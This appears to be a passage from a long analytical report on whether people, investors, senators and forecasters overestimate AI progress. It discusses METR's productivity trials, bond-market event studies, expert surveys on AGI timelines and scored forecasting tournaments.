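Biswas and colleagues told their participants after every round whether the AI had been right. People at work often get no feedback on whether AI saves them time, because they rarely do the same job both with and without it. METR addressed this problem in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced software developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one.

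Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but afterwards the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

The outside experts METR asked for predictions did no better. On average, economists expected AI to cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning researchers expected a 38% cut. Strong benchmark scores and the developers' own enthusiasm were both misleading in this case, since AI made the work slower.

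However, the trial was a poor basis for claims about programmers in general. It had only sixteen developers, and they knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to contribute. The study of more than 100,000 GitHub users described earlier found that programmers who adopted AI tools released more software, although the tools were not assigned at random.

People may overestimate the benefits of AI outside programming too. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports studies in which they did so for simple everyday tasks, such as naming an Olympic medallist or writing a short thank-you note. Explaining such a task to an AI may take longer than doing it.

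### METR's second experiment

METR began another experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the resulting data an unreliable signal. The estimates in METR (2026) compare as follows with those of the original trial:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
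| Those who returned for the second experiment | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer intervals include no change. METR nevertheless thinks AI probably sped up developers by late 2025, and that the true gain could be much larger than its estimates. The main problem was selection, since the developers and tasks that AI helped most were the most likely to be missing from the experiment. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that some developers had come to rely on AI so much that they would not work without it, as participants in the randomised trial sometimes had to.

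A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers leave out tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the total time. If the developer keeps four of the five suitable tasks out of the trial, the remaining six take 5.5 hours instead of 6, a saving of only 8%.

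Many developers now run several AI agents at once, as METR noted in its February 2026 progress report. A task may take an agent an hour while the developer does something else, so the time from start to finish is no longer a good measure of how much work the developer did.

Bowley complains that some posts presented the 18% figure as a proven gain. The slowdown from early 2025 could be misused in the opposite way, by treating it as a lasting fact about AI. METR has said that its participants were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) also quotes its warning that the data are "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

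Surveys avoid the selection problem because nobody has to give up AI to answer one. In May, METR (2026) published a survey that asked people how much AI had increased their speed and, separately, the value of what they produced. METR warned that respondents have trouble answering complicated numerical questions accurately. The 2025 trial supports this warning, since developers in it misjudged their speed by about 40 percentage points.

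### From tasks to timelines

These experiments measured participants' beliefs about what an existing system could do on particular tasks. None of them asked participants when they expected AGI or showed them an AI lab's announcement. Someone may wrongly expect ChatGPT to be good at easy arithmetic because it solved a hard problem, and still have no opinion about what AI will do in 2030.

Human projection suggests that news of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad should raise expectations more than news of equal progress at an ordinary job, such as booking travel, because few people could win that medal. To test this, researchers could show randomly chosen groups one announcement, the other or neither, and ask each group for the probability of specific events by specific dates. Another group could read the Olympiad announcement along with its conditions, such as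 the number of attempts and the amount of computing power. If their forecasts were more modest than those of people who read the announcement without them, leaving out the conditions would be part of what raises expectations.

An announcement can contain real news, so higher expectations might be justified, and the researchers would have to score each group's forecasts once the dates had passed. They should also repeat the questions after a few weeks to check whether the announcement had a lasting effect on people's beliefs or only changed their answers that afternoon.

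## How the press, investors and legislators respond to announcements

Outside an experiment, researchers cannot randomly assign who hears about a new model, so they study how announcements affect expectations by looking for changes in newspapers, prices, speeches and forecasts. A change alone is not evidence of hype, since a company's share price should jump if it proves that its new drug works. A jump is more suspicious if the price soon falls back without new information, or if investors are responding to an unsupported claim.

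### Newspaper coverage

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz searched more than 3 million New York Times articles published between 1986 and 2016. They found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI and had three paid online workers rate how pessimistic or optimistic each one was about AI's future. The workers also marked particular hopes and fears, such as better health care or losing control of AI.

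Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. The share of articles mentioning AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from 2009. Complaints that AI was making too little progress were most common in 1988, when the expert-systems boom was ending. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level, though the workers marked this fear only 231 times in all.

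Newspapers' pessimism in 1988 was justified, because they were reporting real trouble in the industry. Fast and Horvitz say the cause of the rise in coverage after 2009 is unclear, though they mention the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting on AI's long-term risks. Yearly counts are too coarse to link coverage to a single announcement.

Tone is also a poor measure of hype. In a 2010 article that Fast and Horvitz quote, experts predicted that smart machines would someday tutor students, assist surgeons and drive cars safely. The prediction was very optimistic, but it gave no date, and much of it has since happened. Measuring hype requires comparing each claim with the evidence available when it was made, which takes far longer than rating its tone.

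J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism analysed 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

This is good evidence that companies decide much of what newspapers write about AI. It doesn't show that the articles were wrong, since a new product can be news. A more revealing study would follow a false claim, such as the one OpenAI made in October 2025 about ten Erdős problems, and count how many of the outlets that repeated it also reported the correction.

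### How an event study works

Economists measure a market's reaction to news with an event study, which compares the change in prices from just before the news to just after it with their usual movement. Other news can move prices on the same days, so economists average over many similar events and hope that the effects of unrelated news cancel out.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, applied this method to US government bonds. They chose bonds because a share price mixes beliefs about one company's profits with beliefs about the whole economy, while a government bond pays a fixed sum. Its yield is the annual return to someone who buys it today and keeps it until it pays out:

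Yield = (payment ÷ price)^(1/years) − 1

For example, a bond that pays $100 in ten years and costs $64.39 has a yield of 4.5%. If more people want to save, they bid up the price, and at $65.01 the yield falls to 4.4%.

In standard theory, people who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save, so yields should rise. Yields should also rise if people think AI may kill everyone, because they may not live to spend their savings. Greater uncertainty about future income would push yields down, because people would save more as a precaution.

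In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Their method has three steps:

1. They take the daily change in yields and estimate the average change on each day from 30 trading days before a release to 30 days after it. Where two releases are close together, the estimate allows for both.
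2. They add up these daily averages to get the total change around a release.
3. They repeat the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates, keeping the same number in each year, to find out how often chance produces a change as large.

Bond yields fell around AI releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and were still lower about six weeks later. With a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, random dates produced such a large fall only about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds. With the 30-day window, the figure was 13%, which is too high to rule out chance. A second test, which doesn't assume that companies pick their release dates at random, gave 8% and 15% for the two windows, respectively.

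Much of the fall in yields came in the two or three weeks before a release. News may have leaked, since some outsiders try new models early, but the early fall could also mean that something else was moving yields.

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by how predictions of when a general AI system will arrive changed on the forecasting site Metaculus. The median date (half of the predicted probability lies before it) moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly around the releases where it moved earlier, but not around the others. Over the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more when the date moved earlier by more, but this relationship disappeared over the longer window.

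### What falling yields could mean

The falls in bond yields are the opposite of what standard theory predicts for exciting news about AI. In the first version of their paper, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, Andrews and Farboodi said that the falls corresponded to lower expected growth, a lower chance of an extreme outcome, or both. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted that version's abstract in a 2025 post titled *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* and answered "No". In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, since releases move the price of bonds unrelated to AI. The two answers are less contradictory than they sound, because investors can take AI seriously and still expect less growth from it than before.

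Andrews and Farboodi discuss several explanations:

| What investors may believe after a release | Why yields would fall |
|---|---|
| Growth will be slower than they thought | They expect to be poorer later, so they save more |
| Extinction or unlimited abundance is less likely | Savings are more likely to be useful |
| AI will enrich shareholders but not the people who buy bonds | Bond buyers expect to be poorer, so they save more |
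| AI will mostly enrich people who are already wealthy | Wealthy people save a large share of what they gain |
| Growth will improve the government's finances | Its bonds become safer |

The last three explanations are compatible with great optimism about AI. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, favour the last one, which concerns the risk of a US government default. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for it, because the price of insurance against such a default hardly changed around the releases.

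The first two explanations require surprisingly large changes in expectations. In a simple model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, the total of about 1.5 points would eliminate most of the usual US growth. Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible and treat its estimates as a reason to look at other explanations.

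*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open models, which anyone can download and run, such as Meta's Llama. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around 24 closed releases and rose by about as much around 23 open ones, for a combined change of roughly zero. Because open and closed models use similar technology, the difference may reflect investors' views about who will profit from AI, or different economic news around the two sets of dates.

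Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. He tried dividing the releases in several other ways, including by how good the model was and whether it was Chinese. With so few releases and so many ways to divide them, one division could easily look important by chance.

Neither paper found evidence of hype. The change in yields did not reverse within six weeks, as it should after a brief overreaction, though an overreaction can last longer. Andrews and Farboodi also found no clear pattern in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares. Nvidia sells chips to several of the laboratories, so its shares would be an obvious place to see investors routinely overreacting to new models.

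### Nvidia and DeepSeek

Nvidia's shares reacted sharply once, falling 17% on 27 January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any American company until then. The fall was far larger than the shares' typical daily move of about 3% at the time.

On 27 January, investors worried that DeepSeek had built a strong model cheaply and that laboratories might therefore need fewer of Nvidia's chips. But much of what alarmed them was already public. DeepSeek had published its most quoted figure, a training cost of about $5.6 million, a month earlier with another model, and that figure covered only the final training run. Cheaper AI could also raise demand for chips if people used much more of it.

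Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the next day, recovering a little over 40% of the loss, and by the end of June they had passed their earlier price. The quick rebound suggests that investors had overreacted and become too pessimistic about the company. But they may have had good reasons to change their minds overnight, and other news could explain the rise by June. One company on one day can't show how markets usually behave. An event study that looked only at the days right after R1's release would have missed the fall.

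### Companies that only claimed to use AI

False claims provide a better test, because there is no technical progress behind them for investors to respond to. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a total of $400,000 over false statements about their use of AI. In April 2025 prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases, but prosecutors said workers in the Philippines completed them by hand.

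People don't usually risk prosecution for a worthless label, so these cases suggest that "AI" attracts money. They don't show how much, since some of Nate's investors may have liked the idea of the app and hardly cared how it worked. The number of cases is also a poor guide to how common such claims are, because regulators catch only some offenders.

The economists Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that changed their names to internet-style ones, mostly by adding ".com", in 1998 and 1999, during the internet boom. In the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares gained 74% on average beyond what the market's movement would explain. Companies that did little or no business online gained as well.

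These gains did not reverse soon afterwards, though most internet shares collapsed from 2000. Prices can stay high for months without a sound basis, so the lack of a quick rebound in bond yields is only weak evidence that investors had judged the new models correctly. Researchers could repeat the study with companies that add "AI" to their names, after checking which of them sold AI products.

### What senators took from witnesses

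Researchers have to study legislators' responses through their statements, because share prices only reflect how investors respond. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach read the testimony, grouped the statements by theme and found three assumptions that industry witnesses and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead it to protect American values.

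The clearest example of a claim becoming stronger as it was repeated is about AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company hoped to build tools that would one day help cure cancer and deal with climate change, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

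Leach quotes little about AGI itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell estimated that it would be worth at least $14 quadrillion if researchers build it, and Blumenthal thought "superhuman AI" might be only a couple of years away. Blumenthal also dismissed a pause in development, saying "I don't think it's going to happen" and comparing the industry to a gold rush. Leach sees this as a belief in inevitability that discourages regulation. Blumenthal's prediction was correct for the six-month pause that experts, including two of the witnesses, had called for in 2023.

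The order of the hearings weakens the idea that senators learned these assumptions from the witnesses. Senator Cory Booker used the image of the AI genie being out of the bottle at the first hearing, and William Dally of Nvidia used it at the third, although Leach quotes Dally first. Senator Chris Coons also warned at the first hearing about AI that reinforces the Chinese system, while Rijul Gupta, who heads a deepfake detection company, warned against China's approach to regulation at the fifth. Senators and executives may have taken both ideas from the same newspapers, or from older arguments about technology.

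Leach says the participants overwhelmingly represented industry, and in one passage counts ten of sixteen. The paper's list has 21 names and classes eight simply as technology industry. Thirteen have some present or past tie to it, including critics such as Gary Marcus. Leach also starts from the view that AI models only copy, and gives representative quotations instead of counting how often each assumption came up or was challenged. The study shows that some senators repeated optimistic claims without the caveats, but not how many did so or whether it changed a vote.

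A researcher could learn more by following one claim whose author later withdrew it. Senators who were tracking the evidence would drop it too.

### Forecast dates that moved later

Forecasting sites record expectations directly. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) asks Metaculus users when a single system will be able to do several things, including pass a type of Turing test (conversing well enough to be taken for a person), do well on a university-entrance mathematics exam and learn an old video game. These requirements are easier than those of the question Andrews and Farboodi used. The table gives the median forecast date at five points in time and the wait each implied.

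| When | Median date | Implied wait |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 32 months |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 21 months |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 months |

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, between the second and third rows, and the date moved only 13 days earlier. Over the next two months it moved six months later, even though Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in that time. Several things happened between any two rows, so the table can't show the effect of one release. The 30 releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied don't show a reliable effect either. If each release were equally likely to move the date earlier or later, 17 or more of the 30 would move it earlier about 29% of the time.

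The date moved from 2027 to 2028 while AI systems were improving, which seems odd. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, rose from 55.0% to 80.9% over the survey period. By July 2026 leading models had also nearly saturated ARC-AGI-2. Forecasters might have concluded that these benchmarks were not very relevant to the question's requirements. A system could also be able to meet all the requirements before anyone runs the tests.

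But the date could have moved later without any bad news. In August 2025 Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. January came and the question stayed open. Someone who had believed those figures and learned nothing else should then have dropped the first 25% and taken the middle of what was left:

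New median = the date by which the old forecast gave 25% + (75% ÷ 2) = 62.5%

That date lies between April 2027 and June 2030. If the probability were spread evenly between them, the date would be November 2028. More of it probably fell in the earlier years, which would make the new median somewhat earlier, but more time had passed by July 2026, which should have made it later. The actual median of August 2028 is therefore about what waiting alone would produce, or even a little early. Forecasters may have learned from the better scores, which would have partly offset the effect of waiting.

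The same effect complicates the bond study. Each release window lasts about six weeks, during which the median should drift later even without news. Forecasters may have learned nothing new from some of the 13 releases that Andrews and Farboodi counted as disappointing. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose around three of those 13 releases and fell around only one.

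## Surveys and scored forecasts of AI progress

The Metaculus dates show what forecasters expect, but not how good they are at forecasting AI. To assess that, researchers have used old predictions, surveys of people who work on AI, and short-term forecasts that can be scored.

### Ninety-five old predictions

According to a popular joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this on 95 predicted dates. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had collected the predictions from publications since 1950. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range.

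The joke was fairly accurate, since 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. A rival theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, had little support. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like 15 predictions that had already failed.

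Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion about experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, noticed that the data had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column about how people arrived at their dates, as Grace explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016). In that column, "expert authority" seems to have meant either that an expert gave no reasons or that a non-expert relied on experts. Experts who gave reasons were therefore counted as non-experts, and five people, including I. J. Good and Hans Moravec, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

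Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who made them. The share that put AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% for researchers working on AGI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The groups do seem to differ, though each contains few predictions. AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they know more, or because people who think AGI is a century away probably choose other careers.

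Muehlhauser found another problem with the sample. In a version of the collection with 65 forecasts, 46 came from three sources: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who had met in the 1990s, largely through mailing lists, and 23 from a series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who searched for predictions worked with the Singularity Institute, which one of those futurists had co-founded, so they may have collected the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. A search by people who knew other AI researchers might have produced quite different dates.

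Some of Armstrong and Sotala's findings still hold. Predictions often differed by fifty years, so many of them must be badly wrong, whenever AI arrives. Every group except the miscellaneous one still favoured dates 10 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Someone who said "twenty years" in 1960 and someone who said it in 1990 can't both be right, although either guess might have been reasonable at the time.

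Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for the poor record also still holds, because it doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Experts judge well when they repeat a task and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody has had that kind of feedback about AGI. They also distinguish "grind", which needs only work and money, from "insight", which needs a new idea. People can often estimate how long grind will take, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. A forecaster who extends a trend in computing power to AGI assumes that the remaining work is all grind.

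### One question in two wordings

A survey avoids some of these problems by asking everyone on a list the same question. Muehlhauser knew of no surveys on human-level AI between the 1972 survey of computer scientists and one in 2005. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports group medians ranging from 2040, for people at AGI conferences, to 2050, for the most-cited AI researchers and members of a Greek AI association. The mean dates were 22 to 47 years later than the medians, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 but none before 2012.

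AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys, inviting researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two questions, each put to some of the participants. One asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asks when "full automation of labor" will arrive, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the years by which each milestone has a 50% chance of being reached, based on the combined answers.

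| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In 2023 the surveyed researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years later than every task, even though occupations consist of tasks. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines, but the question told participants to consider only what would be feasible. The survey's organisers don't know the reason for the gap. Participants asked about occupations had first considered several particular jobs, which may have brought obstacles to mind, and only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

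A company that wants AGI to sound close can quote 2047, the survey's date for every task, while a sceptic can quote 2116, the same survey's date for every occupation. This 69-year gap is nearly six times the 12 years by which the task date moved between 2022 and 2023. Changes over time in the answers to one wording are more informative. Since 2022, the task date has moved 17 years earlier and the occupation date 66 years earlier.

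Unlike in the joke, the forecast wait for machines that can do every task has shrunk, from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022 and 18 in 2024. The forecast date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, as AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) noted. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so researchers saw a lot of technical progress and publicity at the same time, and the surveys can't separate their effects.

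The combined dates also depend on choices analysts make, which participants never see. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts fit a curve to the three points each person gives and then combine the curves. If someone gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 40% within 50, they never name a 50% date, so it has to be read off the curve the analyst chose.

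AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024 but did not announce the survey until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and that about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list.

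### A 23% that was not a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute puts questions about AI to a panel called LEAP, made up of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions). In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually say each description fitted best. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%.

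The institute's report first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and commentators such as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated it. The blogger titotal objected. According to a comment on the institute's forum post *Introducing LEAP*, the institute then restored the question's original wording.

The two readings can differ a lot. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but thinks 23% of colleagues will call it rapid, should answer 23% while giving the rapid scenario almost no chance. Another expert, who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will call progress rapid and a 77% chance that nobody will, should also answer 23%, but here the answer is also the probability of rapid progress. The correction therefore means that nobody can tell from this question whether experts were more or less cautious than the institute had reported.

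### The 2026 panel

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AGI would arrive, defining AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median forecast of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

These dates are conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel's median estimate of the chance of this was 80%. An expert with both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so the unconditional 50% date would be later than 2050.

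The definition is also demanding. A system that surpassed nearly all professionals in every office job but one would fail it, though it would probably satisfy OpenAI's charter. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers using a definition closer to the ability of a well-trained person across many intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years. But 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have thought this while also believing that AGI already existed or would within five years. The poll is small, and its respondents may not be typical.

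The LEAP panel also forecast the length of software tasks that AI models could complete, which can be checked against METR's measurements. In April 2026 the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% reliability, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, the slower of METR's two rates. At the faster rate METR had measured since 2024, task length would reach about 11 hours.

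Experts expected models to reach an eight-hour time horizon in 2030, superforecasters in 2028 and the public in 2037. Even if that horizon doubled only every seven months, models would get there in the autumn of 2027. The median expert therefore expected progress to slow, or perhaps doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to measure it.

### What AI researchers think of public perceptions

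In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked researchers whether current perceptions of AI's capabilities matched reality. Of those who answered, 79% disagreed. The question didn't distinguish between overestimating and underestimating AI, but 74% said hype was steering the direction of research, so most presumably meant that people overestimate it.

AAAI let its 475 respondents choose which topics to answer, and only about 170 (36%) chose this one. Researchers annoyed by hype had more reason to pick it. Those who answered were also giving their impression of what other people believe, which AAAI didn't measure. A researcher can be right that the public overrates today's systems and still underrate next year's. Four months after AAAI published the results, language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

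### The 2022 tournament

That gold medal was one of the questions in a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. To score such forecasts, researchers often use the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, which scored 0.95, and the specialists gave 8.6%, which scored 0.84.

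Both groups did poorly on three language-model benchmarks too. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they had assigned to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
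| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four mistakes are related, because the same advances in language models improved all four results, and anyone who failed to foresee those advances would get every question wrong. The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did, and hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

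By the time of the institute's analysis, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. On those questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

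This is a respectable result for trend extrapolation, though it isn't specific to AI. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules are hard to beat on those. The result also covers only about two years, so it is little evidence of how well an AI trend can be extended for a decade.

### The 2025 survey

At the end of 2024, 421 readers of the website AI Digest responded to its invitation to make forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the outcomes. The last column shows how often the outcome fell inside the 80% confidence intervals that some respondents gave.

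| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
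| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Forecasters were very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and too low on Cybench and OSWorld. Some had expected companies not to publish high hacking scores because these would draw attention to the danger. The median forecast was clearly too high only on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions were the reason. OpenAI's later audit makes faulty questions a more plausible explanation. If the 82 problems it found faulty were unsolvable, the highest possible score was about 84%, below the median forecast.

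The FrontierMath question provides rare direct evidence of how an announcement changes forecasts, because OpenAI presented o3 while the survey was open. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% too low before the presentation and about 10% too high after it. The announcement made forecasts more accurate, although forecasters overreacted slightly to a score that Epoch's own test of the released model did not match. Respondents chose when to answer, so the early and late groups may have differed in other ways.

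The revenue forecast was the least accurate, partly because the survey's starting figure for OpenAI was four months old. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. Applied to the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, that growth gives $22 billion, so the old figure explains about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, as the companies' revenue rose almost fivefold.

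Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance for cyberattacks, 65% for autonomous behaviour and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. They doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings.

These forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI. AI Digest found them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, answering at about the same time and using nearly the same definition, gave 2042. Even so, AI Digest's forecasters underestimated AI revenue by almost half. They also greatly overestimated how much AI would worry the public.

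### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues published *AI 2027*. In their scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people, a process often called an intelligence explosion. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the outset that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year and that his median had already moved to 2028, but many readers took the title as the forecast.

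The most likely year for an event can differ from the median year and still be improbable, which matters when someone scores the forecast. A forecaster might give the event a 10% chance of happening before 2027, 22% in 2027, 19% in 2028 and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is then 2027 and the median is 2028, but the forecaster gives a 78% chance that the event will not happen in 2027.

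Unlike most people who predict AGI, the team had described measurable steps along the way. It graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure it later raised to 75%. At those rates, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would happen after 37 months (spring 2028) or 32 months (the end of 2027).

The team graded its own work, and a single percentage combines quite different measures. Most importantly, the grades cover only the period before AI is supposed to dramatically speed up its own development. A scenario could get 2025 exactly right and still be wrong about that speed-up, which everything later in the scenario depends on.

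The team's own forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In December 2025 the *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's earlier models had, partly because the team expected AI to help less in the years before full automation. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines. In November it published an update, listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Revising a forecast is good practice, but a forecaster who publishes several dates can easily point to the best one afterwards, so the fair test of *AI 2027* is the version from April 2025.

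### Which way forecasters have been wrong

The well-known forecasts of human-level AI that have failed so far, including Herbert Simon's and the 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection, all gave dates that were too early. Until AGI arrives, a date can only be proven wrong by being too early. If AGI arrived in 2030, everyone who had said 2060 would be wrong too, and by a bigger margin than many of the optimists. The failures show that those particular forecasters were too optimistic, but they can't show that people who give dates for AGI generally are.

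Recent forecasts of benchmark scores have more often been too low than too high. The 2022 tournament is the clearest example of forecasts that were too low. Respondents to the 2025 survey were much more accurate, perhaps because they had seen the intervening progress. The *AI 2027* team's forecasts were too high.

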